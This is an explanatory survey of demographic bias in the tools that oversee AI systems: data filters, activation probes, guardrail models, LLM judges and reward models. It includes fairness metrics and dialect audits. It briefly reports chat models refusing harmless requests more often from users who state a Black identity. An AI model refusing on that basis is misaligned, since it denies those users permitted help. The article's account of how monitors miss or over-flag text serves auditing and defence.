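# Demographic bias in the embedding models, language-model judges and reward models used to oversee AI

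## What the tools do and what counts as demographic bias

Companies that build and run AI systems rely on other models to oversee those systems. An oversight tool is any model that filters, flags, grades or scores text, whether a person or another model wrote it. The tool shows demographic bias when it treats texts worse, or misjudges them more often, because of the gender, race, origin, dialect or language of someone connected with them. The effects of this bias depend on where the tool is used. A biased filter can remove a community's writing from a model's training data, and a biased monitor can block one group's harmless requests or miss abuse aimed at another group. Much of the vocabulary for measuring this bias comes from older work on automated decisions about loans and bail.

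### Five kinds of tool

A training-data filter gives each document, usually a web page, a score or a verdict, and developers leave the documents that fail out of the model's training data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common design in which developers train a classifier to distinguish a chosen set of good documents from ordinary web text. The classifier scores each web document from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the good set, and the developers keep the top-scoring share. "Quality" here means resemblance to the chosen documents, so a writer whose English looks different may be at a disadvantage.

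An embedding-based monitor scores a text using its embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Some monitors, called probes, instead use activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. In the simplest version the score is s = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of numbers, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1. If s exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or starts some other safeguard. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes of this family to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has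 already computed the activations.

Guardrail models are language models trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe according to a written list of harms. Those that *TRACE* (2026) compares check both the user's prompt and the chat model's response, and at least one, PolyGuard, also reports whether the response was a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a variant that takes the policy as input along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning; the developer decides what to do with the verdict. Older safety classifiers infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples, so they can also learn whatever else the "unsafe" examples have in common.

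An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade one answer or choose between two. People may use its output to rank competing models or to label data for other tools. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the stakes of conversations from 1 to 10. They discarded the middling scores and those GPT-4o marked as low-confidence, then used the rest as ground truth for training and testing their probes. They also checked some of the labels by hand, and the hand labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

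A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers then adjust a chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Often they set no score threshold and flag no answers. Bias in a reward model means answers of equal merit get different scores.

### Chains of tools

Running a large model over every message is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. Operators therefore screen messages with a cheaper classifier first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select content for review by its Safety Reasoner, which is more expensive to run. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave their probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper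 one count as attacks, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent to the language model, the combination made fewer errors on the researchers' weighted measure than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

The low-compute first stage is often too weak to decide anything by itself. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when they let it flag 1% of the others, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. They argue that a looser threshold is acceptable at the first stage because a false alarm there only uses some computing time. That is true for the operator, but a user whose harmless message goes on to the second stage could be wrongly flagged again there. If the first stage refers messages in one dialect more often than those in another, speakers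 of that dialect face this risk more often.

Training data can also pass through several filters in sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. They first applied a keyword list, which cleared about 92% of documents without further review. In one version of the pipeline, a trained classifier then reviewed the rest and dropped only those that scored above a threshold, so a document caught by the keyword list could still be kept. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list caught. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a harsher arrangement. After a first pass with simple rules, a model scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a low score on any one of the four removes it, which cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2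 billion. A page with a good safety score is therefore still removed if its writing score is low, which matters if the writing score falls with dialect.

Some tools are also trained on labels that other tools produce. *Luxical* (2025) describes how the standard FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects educational web pages, was trained on scores from a prompted language model. Any bias in those scores would carry over into how the filter classifies pages, and nobody could trace it to its source by inspecting the filter alone.

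### Where a group enters, and by what cue

Information about a demographic group can enter an oversight decision in three ways. The text being judged may mention the group, as a comment about gay men does regardless of who wrote it. The author may belong to the group, and the writing may hint at this without stating it. Or the text may be a model's answer to a user who signaled membership in the group elsewhere, in a profile or an earlier message.

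In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) similarly separated gender bias by role: the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who speaks. An addressee is close to a user who has signaled a group, though not quite the same. Their results suggest that gender affects language differently in each role. A classifier trained on the gender of speakers was right 78% of the time for speakers, but only 47% of the time for the people the text was about.

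Some studies conflate how a tool treats text about a group with how it treats text by the group's members. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial moderation services and asked whether they treat content from minority users unfairly. Most of their data came from the Jigsaw collection of online comments, whose labels record the identities that a comment mentions. A comment labeled "female" may come from a man complaining about women. The audit is therefore evidence of how the services treat comments about groups, but it provides little evidence of how they treat the groups' own members.

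Wherever it appears, a demographic cue can be explicit or implicit. Explicit cues, such as labels, identity terms and pronouns, state group membership, while implicit cues, such as a first name, a dialect or the language of writing, leave it unstated. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on the same requests for health, pay and legal advice. One version included a stored note that the user was a Black male, another included a note that the user's name was Tyrone, and a third put the question itself into African American English (AAE), with "I done had" in place of "I have had". Across 14.8 million prompts and three chat models, they measured how much each cue changed the answers from those given with no cue. The changes depended more on how the prompt signaled race than on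 which race it signaled. Under the same type of cue, the changes for Black and White users were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. For the same group under different types of cue, the correlation was 0.66, and AAE agreed least with the others, at about 0.49.

Those figures come from chat models giving advice and may not carry over to monitors or judges, but the warning does. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that in two open chat models, a stated Black identity raised the refusal rate, while an instruction in AAE lowered it almost to zero. Their AAE instruction was a single slangy sentence that opens with "Yo", so some of the effect may come from the casual tone. Still, an audit that tests only stated identities could miss what happens to people who never state theirs, or get the direction of the effect wrong.

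### Counting the errors

Suppose two groups each write 10,000 texts, 500 of them harmful, and one monitor screens them all. The base rate, the share of a group's texts that really are harmful, is 5% for both. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful texts in each group, so its false-negative rate, the share of harmful texts it misses, is 10% for both. The groups differ only in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts the monitor flags, which is 2% for group A and 4% for group B.

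| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts (base rate) | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Harmful texts caught | 450 | 450 |
| Harmful texts missed (false-negative rate) | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Harmless texts flagged (false-positive rate) | 190 (2%) | 380 (4%) |
| All flags (flag rate) | 640 (6.4%) | 830 (8.3%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 54% |

Harmless texts outnumber harmful ones by nineteen to one, so a difference of two percentage points in the error rate on harmless texts produces many more errors. The monitor wrongly flags 380 texts from group B and 190 from group A, and nearly half of its flags on group B are mistakes. This is over-flagging, a higher false-positive rate for one group. Under-flagging is a higher false-negative rate, and whom it harms depends on the group's role in the text. If the harmful texts are insults aimed at the group, under-flagging leaves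 the group's members exposed.

The flag rates in the table also differ, 6.4% against 8.3%, so the monitor fails demographic parity, the requirement that all groups have equal flag rates. In this example the gap does come from bias, but we couldn't tell that from the flag rates alone. If a group C had 1,000 harmful texts among its 10,000, and the monitor had the same error rates as for group A, it would catch 900 harmful texts and wrongly flag 180 harmless ones, for a flag rate of 10.8%. The gap between groups A and C would be larger than the gap between A and B, even though the monitor's error rates for A and C are the same. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity when base rates differ.

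Equal flag rates do not show that a monitor is unbiased. If the monitor wrongly flagged 380 of group B's harmless texts and caught only 260 of the harmful ones, it would flag 640 in total, the same number as for group A, but with twice as many false flags and 48% of the harmful texts missed. Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed a condition they named equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal error rates among both the actual positives and the actual negatives, here the harmful and the harmless texts. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that equal flag rates and equalized odds conflict only where base rates differ.

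This difficulty arises in real audits. Among comments that mention a sexual orientation, Achara and Chhabra found a gap of 13 percentage points between how often OpenAI's moderation service flagged those about heterosexual people and those about everyone else. The gap is an absolute difference, so it does not show which group of comments the service flagged more often, and comments about gay people may contain a different share of real abuse. The researchers partly accounted for that possibility by repeating the comparison among comments that another classifier had rated as negative toward the group. This comparison is better, but negative comments are not necessarily harmful. They also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed the gaps for one service and widened them for another, so a disparity measured at one threshold may not hold at another.

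A gap in false-positive rates is stronger evidence of bias than a gap in flag rates, but it too can have an innocent cause. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that when the true distribution of risk differs between groups, even an accurate score with one threshold for everyone produces different error rates. In the work on Gemini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If such questions made up 2% of one group's harmless prompts and 10% of another's, the false-positive rates would be about 0.6% and 1.7%, even though the classifier had no information about the group. Whether that is bias is debatable. The explanation doesn't help the people wrongly flagged, and the operator has chosen how much weight to give those errors. In setting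 thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times the weight of one on a harmless question that resembles an attack.

A difference in base rates also doesn't show that the tool is unbiased, because those rates depend on people's judgments of which texts are harmful. Corbett-Davies and Goel use arrests to illustrate what they call label bias. If police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offense, a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk for the group arrested more often. Similarly, if annotators mistake a dialect for hostility, the labels will show a high base rate of harmful text for its speakers, and a tool that repeats their mistake will look accurate.

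A counterfactual test avoids the problem of unequal base rates by changing only the group cue in a text. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 HateCheck sentence templates that keep the same correct label whichever of seven group names is inserted, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. If a classifier changes its verdict when only the name changes, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and differences in how the groups behave cannot explain the error. The test does not measure how often such sentences appear in real traffic or how many people the error affects. It also requires texts that mean the same thing for every group, and another 132 HateCheck templates do not meet this requirement. Most of these (81) concern slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, where the correct label can depend on who is speaking.

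## How group information in text embeddings reaches a flag or a score

An embedding-based monitor usually receives text as a list of numbers, with no separate label for the writer's race, gender or dialect. Any group information it uses must therefore be in those numbers. Much of it gets there because embedding models learn meaning from how people use words.

### How embeddings pick up associations

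Older embedding models give each word one vector, or list of numbers. A program counts or predicts which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, and adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors. "Doctor" and "surgeon" get similar vectors because both often appear near "patient" and "hospital". If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", its vector will tend to be closer to the vector for "she" than to the vector for "he".

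Current text embedding models represent a whole sentence or document as a vector. Developers usually start with a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, then train it to produce closer vectors for pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Neither training stage separates what a word means from what people tend to write about those it describes.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, showed that word vectors trained on web text reproduce both prejudices and facts. The same vectors that placed African American names further from pleasant words also accurately reflected the share of women in various occupations. They argue that no purely algorithmic step can pick out the prejudices, because only their harmful consequences distinguish them from other associations.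 These findings explain why the vectors contain such associations, but a tool built on the vectors does not necessarily act on them.

### The association test

To measure these associations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a target word t and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is

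g(t) = average cos(t, a) over A − average cos(t, b) over B

The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, and reports an effect size:

d = (average g over X − average g over Y) / standard deviation of g over all the target words

In an invented example, A is the word "he", B is "she", X is "engineer" and "mechanic", and Y is "nurse" and "librarian".

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | g |
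|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| mechanic | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| librarian | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The averages are 0.08 for X and −0.04 for Y, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.068, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

If every g in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8, so a large effect size can come from tiny differences between vectors. Adding 0.20 to every g wouldn't change d either, although all four words would then lie closer to "he". *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a multilevel version of the test because the traditional one returns only one effect size and p-value.

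Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested word vectors trained on web text and found an effect size of 1.50 for the association of flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size for European American and African American names was 1.41, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words. People taking the original psychological test had shown effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.17, but these are not comparable with the word-vector results because they reflect variation between people rather than between words.

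The researchers also tested names from a field experiment in which identical résumés received 50% more interview offers under European American names. The European American names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. To relate this result to hiring, the researchers had to assume that closeness to pleasant words is a proxy for an invitation to interview. No employer or hiring program used the vectors to make decisions.

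### Gender and names in newer models

The associations persist in recent embedding models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) applied WEAT to embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. The targets were 40 synthetic job postings, half using "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half using "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The attributes were eight male and eight female words, including "son" and "daughter". Agentic postings lay closer to the male words than communal postings did, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45 across job titles and full descriptions.

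Kitahara and Yamaguchi took the vocabulary from earlier research on gendered wording in job advertisements, so the result confirms that the models learned an already documented association. Their further claim that communal postings must lie closer to the female words than to the male ones does not follow, because d compares the two sets of postings with each other, and both could lie closer to the male words.

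In a separate experiment, six chat models acting as recruiters gave women an average recommendation of 6.72 out of 10 for agentic jobs and 7.53 for communal ones. The difference between job types was smaller for men and not statistically significant. This matches the pattern in the embeddings, but the embeddings came from different models, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the embedding result as indirect evidence.

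Associations also vary between embedding models. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared how closely nine models placed occupations to "woman" or "man" and to "girl" or "boy". Most linked nurses with women and leadership jobs with men. But Llama 2, a general language model, placed every occupation, including construction worker, closer to the female words. In a model from Cohere, "lawyer" was closer to "girl" than to "boy" but closer to "man" than to "woman". An audit of one embedding model is therefore weak evidence about a monitor built on another, and even the direction of an association may depend on the words the auditor picks.

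Names can also affect embeddings in ways less tied to stereotypes. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) wrote a two-sentence story in which Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a second version Jelani does the same, and in a third Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models gave the two Alejandro stories a higher similarity score than the two about feeding the bird. Wording may also have contributed to this result, because the second version rewords the original ("tenderly inspected the wounded bird") while the third keeps more of its wording.

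Manchanda and Shivaswamy's larger experiment deals with that problem. They made 20 copies of each of a set of film and book plot summaries, changing only the names of people and countries. If names had no effect, the cosines between copies would be near 1. The average for films ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across the models, and the results for books were similar. The effect remained when they changed only the names of people, even when all the new names came from the same country, so some of it must come from the particular name and not from the group it suggests. The experiment shows that names can move an embedding a long way, but not that names from one group move it toward "harmful" or "low quality".

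### Dialect in embeddings and language models

Measured by cosine similarity, dialect seems to have much less effect. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a small text embedding model from the Gemma 3 family, to compare Standard American English (SAE) texts with versions of the same texts in other dialects. When a rule-based program rewrote the SAE text into one of five dialects, including AAE, the cosines were all above 0.98. For real AAE tweets and SAE versions written by people, the cosine was 0.92. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so the model placed the matched versions very close together. The tweets are probably the better guide to real writing, and they were slightly less similar to their SAE versions than an SAE text was to a copy with about 5% of its characters swapped.

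Two embeddings with a high cosine similarity can still differ in a consistent way. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × cosine). A cosine of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.20, and 0.92 gives 0.40, compared with about 1.09 for unrelated texts. If dialect shifts the embeddings of many texts by that amount in roughly the same direction, a classifier can learn to detect that direction even though every pair has a high cosine.

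Elle tested something similar in nine chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using reasoning problems in AAE and SAE. For each model, a simple linear classifier predicted the dialect from the hidden state, the activations at the point where the model was about to give its answer. It was right at least 99% of the time for every model, against 50% for guessing. This result bears directly on activation probes, which use the same kind of activations from the same kind of models. Even combined with the high cosines, it does not show that a classifier could identify dialect from EmbeddingGemma's vectors, because those cosines came from different models.

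One possible source of the dialect signal is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a language model processes. Tokenizers learn from text in which standard spellings are more common, so "building" may be a single piece while "buildin" becomes several. Elle found that AAE tweets needed an average of 0.07 more pieces per word than their SAE versions, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer pieces than SAE. Changing how a finished model cuts up its input doesn't remove the difference between dialects. When the language models in Elle read text one character at a time, the classifier still identified the dialect 86% to nearly 100% of the time. The gap in reasoning accuracy between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four.

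The models were also worse at predicting AAE than SAE. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their loss measures how badly they do. All nine base models (the versions before chat training) had a higher loss on AAE, by an average of 0.56 nats per piece. This means they gave the piece that came next about 57% as much probability in AAE as in SAE, on a geometric average. A data filter that treats predictable text as good text would therefore score AAE lower than SAE even when the content was the same.

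Elle also compared gradients, which specify how training on a text would change each of a model's weights. Gradients for the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had an average cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE text had about the same effect as switching to AAE. Elle did not train any models, so the experiment cannot show when during training the difference arose, or that it would grow with more training.

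Of the changes that preserved meaning, switching from SAE to AAE altered the models' final hidden states the least but reduced accuracy the most, by 3.1 percentage points. Random typing errors and translations reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. This matters for judging monitors because it shows that closeness between two representations is poor evidence that a system will treat the texts alike. Elle's reward-model experiment also found that preferences between the dialects changed with the task.

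### From a vector to a flag

A linear monitor computes z = w·x + b and then applies the function σ. Because σ keeps the scores in the same order, we can set the threshold on z directly. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of monitor as its baseline. Its x is the average of a language model's activations over all the words in a prompt, so dialect features anywhere in the prompt can affect the score.

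Suppose that the average vector for group B's harmless texts differs from the average for group A's by δ. The average scores then differ by

w·δ = |w| |δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the group difference and the monitor's weights. If the two are at right angles, the average scores are equal, even if another classifier could identify the group perfectly from the same vectors. If δ points partly in the direction that the monitor treats as harmful, group B's scores rise. This can happen through training: when the examples labeled harmful contain more of a group's vocabulary, weights that respond to that vocabulary fit the labels better. Some debiasing methods try to prevent this by removing the group's direction from the vectors.

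A modest shift in a group's average score can double its false-positive rate. If harmless texts from both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the operator sets a threshold that flags 2% of group A's harmless texts, that threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above group A's average. If group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, the threshold is only 1.75 standard deviations above it, and the monitor flags 4.0% of group B's harmless texts. The earlier worked example uses these false-positive rates for groups A and B.

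| Harmless texts flagged, group A | Harmless texts flagged, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 |

Raising the threshold lowers the false-flag rate for both groups but increases the ratio between their rates. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a more extreme case, using census records instead of text. Its simulated system raised an alert when a person matched at least a set number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and Black women 1.49. With a threshold of three matches, the false-alert rate for the men was about four times that for the women. With a threshold of seven, it was about 107 times as high, although the men's rate had fallen from 70% to 8%. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce complaints may therefore increase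 one group's share of the remaining false flags.

The same shift can also make the monitor catch more of group B's harmful texts. If it catches 90% of group A's, and group B's harmful texts also score 0.3 standard deviations higher, it would catch about 94% of group B's, assuming the same normal distribution. Group B would then have more false flags but fewer missed harmful texts. When a monitor screens requests, the extra false flags fall on group B, while other people may be the ones who benefit when it catches harmful requests.

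*How AI Fails* (2025) plots the scores that an automated toxicity model gave to posts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Most SAE posts scored almost exactly zero, while AAE scores were higher and more spread out. The false-positive rate was higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes. When scores are distributed like this, the gap in false-positive rates at a given threshold depends on the shape of both distributions and can't be predicted from the difference in average scores alone.

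The shift of 0.3 is an assumption, but we can roughly check it against Elle's cosines. Suppose that dialect moves every text by the same vector, that texts otherwise vary equally in all directions, and that the monitor's weights are unrelated to dialect. Unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.41, so a typical text lies about √(1 − 0.41) = 0.77 from the average of all texts. The dialect distances of 0.20 and 0.40 then give typical shifts of about 0.26 and 0.52 standard deviations, and group B's scores are as likely to fall as to rise. Dialect actually moves different texts differently, which would reduce the average shift, while training on biased labels could increase it. This rough calculation suggests that a shift of 0.3 is plausible for a monitor that reads such embeddings.

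A group difference can also affect a nonlinear monitor's score through interactions between activations. Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with terms that multiply activations together. A group difference at right angles to the linear weights can still change those products, and therefore the score, so checking only the linear part would miss the effect.

### Do association scores predict unequal treatment?

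Much of the research on bias in embeddings assumed that lowering an association score would make the systems built on the embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption across hundreds of models. They trained word embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and then altered them to weaken or strengthen the gender or migrant associations. They used each set of embeddings in a system that detected hate speech or worked out which person a pronoun referred to, and compared the WEAT effect size with the gap in the system's performance between groups.

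Bias on the association test had no consistent relationship with bias in the tasks. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec, where both the test and the task used stereotypes about occupations. English hate speech detection showed no relationship overall, but the correlation for recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught, was positive when the researchers had altered the finished embeddings and negative when they had altered the training text. Before any alteration, precision was 10 percentage points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

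Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the comparison often paired association tests with unrelated tasks. For example, an effect size for women, men, mathematics and the arts has no obvious connection with hate speech. They repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from the data for each task, and added a comparison between tweets that sounded African American and tweets that sounded White. With these lists, association scores had moderate to high correlations with some measures of unequal performance, but little or none with others. Katô and Miyao concluded that association scores can predict biased behavior in some settings but not in others.

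Other comparisons are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that one variant of WEAT closely tracked gender bias in an occupation classifier, while another popular bias measure tracked it less well, though it tested only five language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications and found that the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the measure was calculated on a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an association score can change while a system's behavior stays the same.

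The formula for the linear score helps explain these results. An association test compares a group difference with a direction chosen by the researcher, such as pleasant versus unpleasant. A monitor's output depends on its own weights, which the test doesn't use. Matching the word lists to the task brings the test's direction closer to the monitor's weights, but the monitor also learns from its labels, and biased labels could produce a gap whatever the embedding looks like. The hate speech detectors in these experiments were also nonlinear.

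The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use an association score to predict the size or direction of a disparity, or to certify that a tool is fair. It is a weaker reason to doubt that group information in embeddings can affect decisions at all. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), cited by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, audited systems that use embeddings to retrieve résumés. The systems favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men were at the greatest disadvantage. Retrieval ranks documents by their similarity to a query, so changes in a vector affect the outcome directly. A harm monitor first applies learned weights and a threshold, so we can't infer the size of its disparity from this result.

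### The missing audits of probes

Searches found no demographic audit of an activation probe or an embedding-based safety monitor. One may exist, but the evidence on these tools is at best very thin. Achara and Chhabra audited commercial moderation services, and only in English. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) checks each stage of a moderation pipeline, including the steps that determine how much of a clip the classifier can read, but it compares source languages and makes no claim about demographic groups.

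*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested harm monitors on 15 language models, using requests that were reworded or framed more persuasively. Probes that read activations at the end of the user's request detected harm less well when the wording changed. Dialect also changes wording while preserving meaning, so it could plausibly affect detection too. Simple probes did about as well as classifiers trained on ordinary sentence embeddings of the same examples. Those embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the models that Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested. When they changed the names in a film plot, the average cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the different copies was only 0.77. It is unknown whether such changes are large enough, and in the right direction, to alter a harm verdict.

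Probes that read activations just before the model replies caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But Mishra and colleagues found that this improvement followed the model's own decision about whether to refuse. A probe that follows refusal decisions could over-flag harmless requests from people who state a Black identity and miss harmful requests in AAE, the pattern that Haq and Saldías found in refusals.

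Researchers could audit a monitor with existing methods by running matched harmless texts in AAE and SAE through it at its normal threshold and counting the flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,140 texts in each dialect, or somewhat fewer if they used the pairing. Elle's collection of roughly 1,200 paired reasoning problems is large enough, but reasoning problems seldom resemble the borderline requests that monitors flag by mistake. A useful audit would also need harmless questions about subjects such as drugs, weapons and computer security, preferably written by people who speak the dialect.

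## Filters and guardrails: whose texts are flagged

Hardly anyone has audited embedding-based monitors for demographic bias, but researchers have studied bias in toxicity classifiers since about 2017, and more recently in training-data filters and guardrail models. They have repeatedly found that these tools flag text about some groups, and text in African American English (AAE), more often than other text. It is harder to establish how many of the extra flags are mistakes.

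### How each tool reaches a verdict

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words. A program discards any document that contains one of them, regardless of the rest of the text. The best-known example is the list used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so the filter discards sex-education pages along with pornographic ones.

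A trained filter scores each text on features learned from labeled examples. The toxicity filter for Dolma, an open collection of training text, was trained on the Jigsaw comments. It uses fastText, which averages the vectors for the words in a text and applies a linear classifier to the average, so it resembles the simplest embedding-based monitors.

A guardrail model outputs its verdict as text, usually "safe" or "unsafe" plus a category of harm. Because it is a language model, it can use the context around a word to interpret it. But it also learned from labeled examples, so it may rely on the same shortcuts as a smaller classifier.

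Context matters most when someone repeats a harmful claim in order to reject it. A filter that can't recognize the rejection will block replies from people who answer attacks on their own group. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested filters on 10,396 statements, half of them hate speech and half replies written to counter it. A reply might say that it is a harmful stereotype to call all Muslims terrorists. A small classifier the researchers had built at IBM flagged 82% of the replies. Among Meta's guardrail models, Llama Guard flagged 9%, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 2% but missed 17% of the hate speech. The researchers cut their own tool's rate to 33% by adding a second classifier trained on contrasting pairs of statements.

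### What toxicity classifiers learned from their labels

Much of the early work dealt with identity terms. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, noticed that their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

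We can use these figures to estimate how often a comment containing the word was toxic. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

share of "gay" comments that are toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than wrong on this data, but it would also treat the word that way in places where people use it mostly to describe themselves.

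Dialect can cause similar errors without any identity term. Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. To measure the problem, they took two collections of tweets labeled by paid annotators, estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, and trained a classifier on each collection.

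The first classifier labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive when the annotators had not, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English. For the second classifier, which used the label "abusive", the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets.

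An audit that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this disparity. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, even though it wrongly flagged AAE tweets five times as often. Researchers had gathered that collection by searching for words from a database of hate speech terms, and annotators labeled 77% of the tweets offensive, with AAE tweets especially likely to get that label. A classifier that called nearly all AAE tweets offensive would therefore have high accuracy on them but still get many of the harmless ones wrong.

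These error rates depend on the annotators' labels being correct, which Sap and colleagues had reason to doubt. They asked new annotators whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Given only the tweet, annotators answered "yes" for 42.5% of AAE tweets. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The annotators may have corrected a misreading or, as the researchers note, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and others later found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. This makes it more plausible that some of the original labels were wrong.

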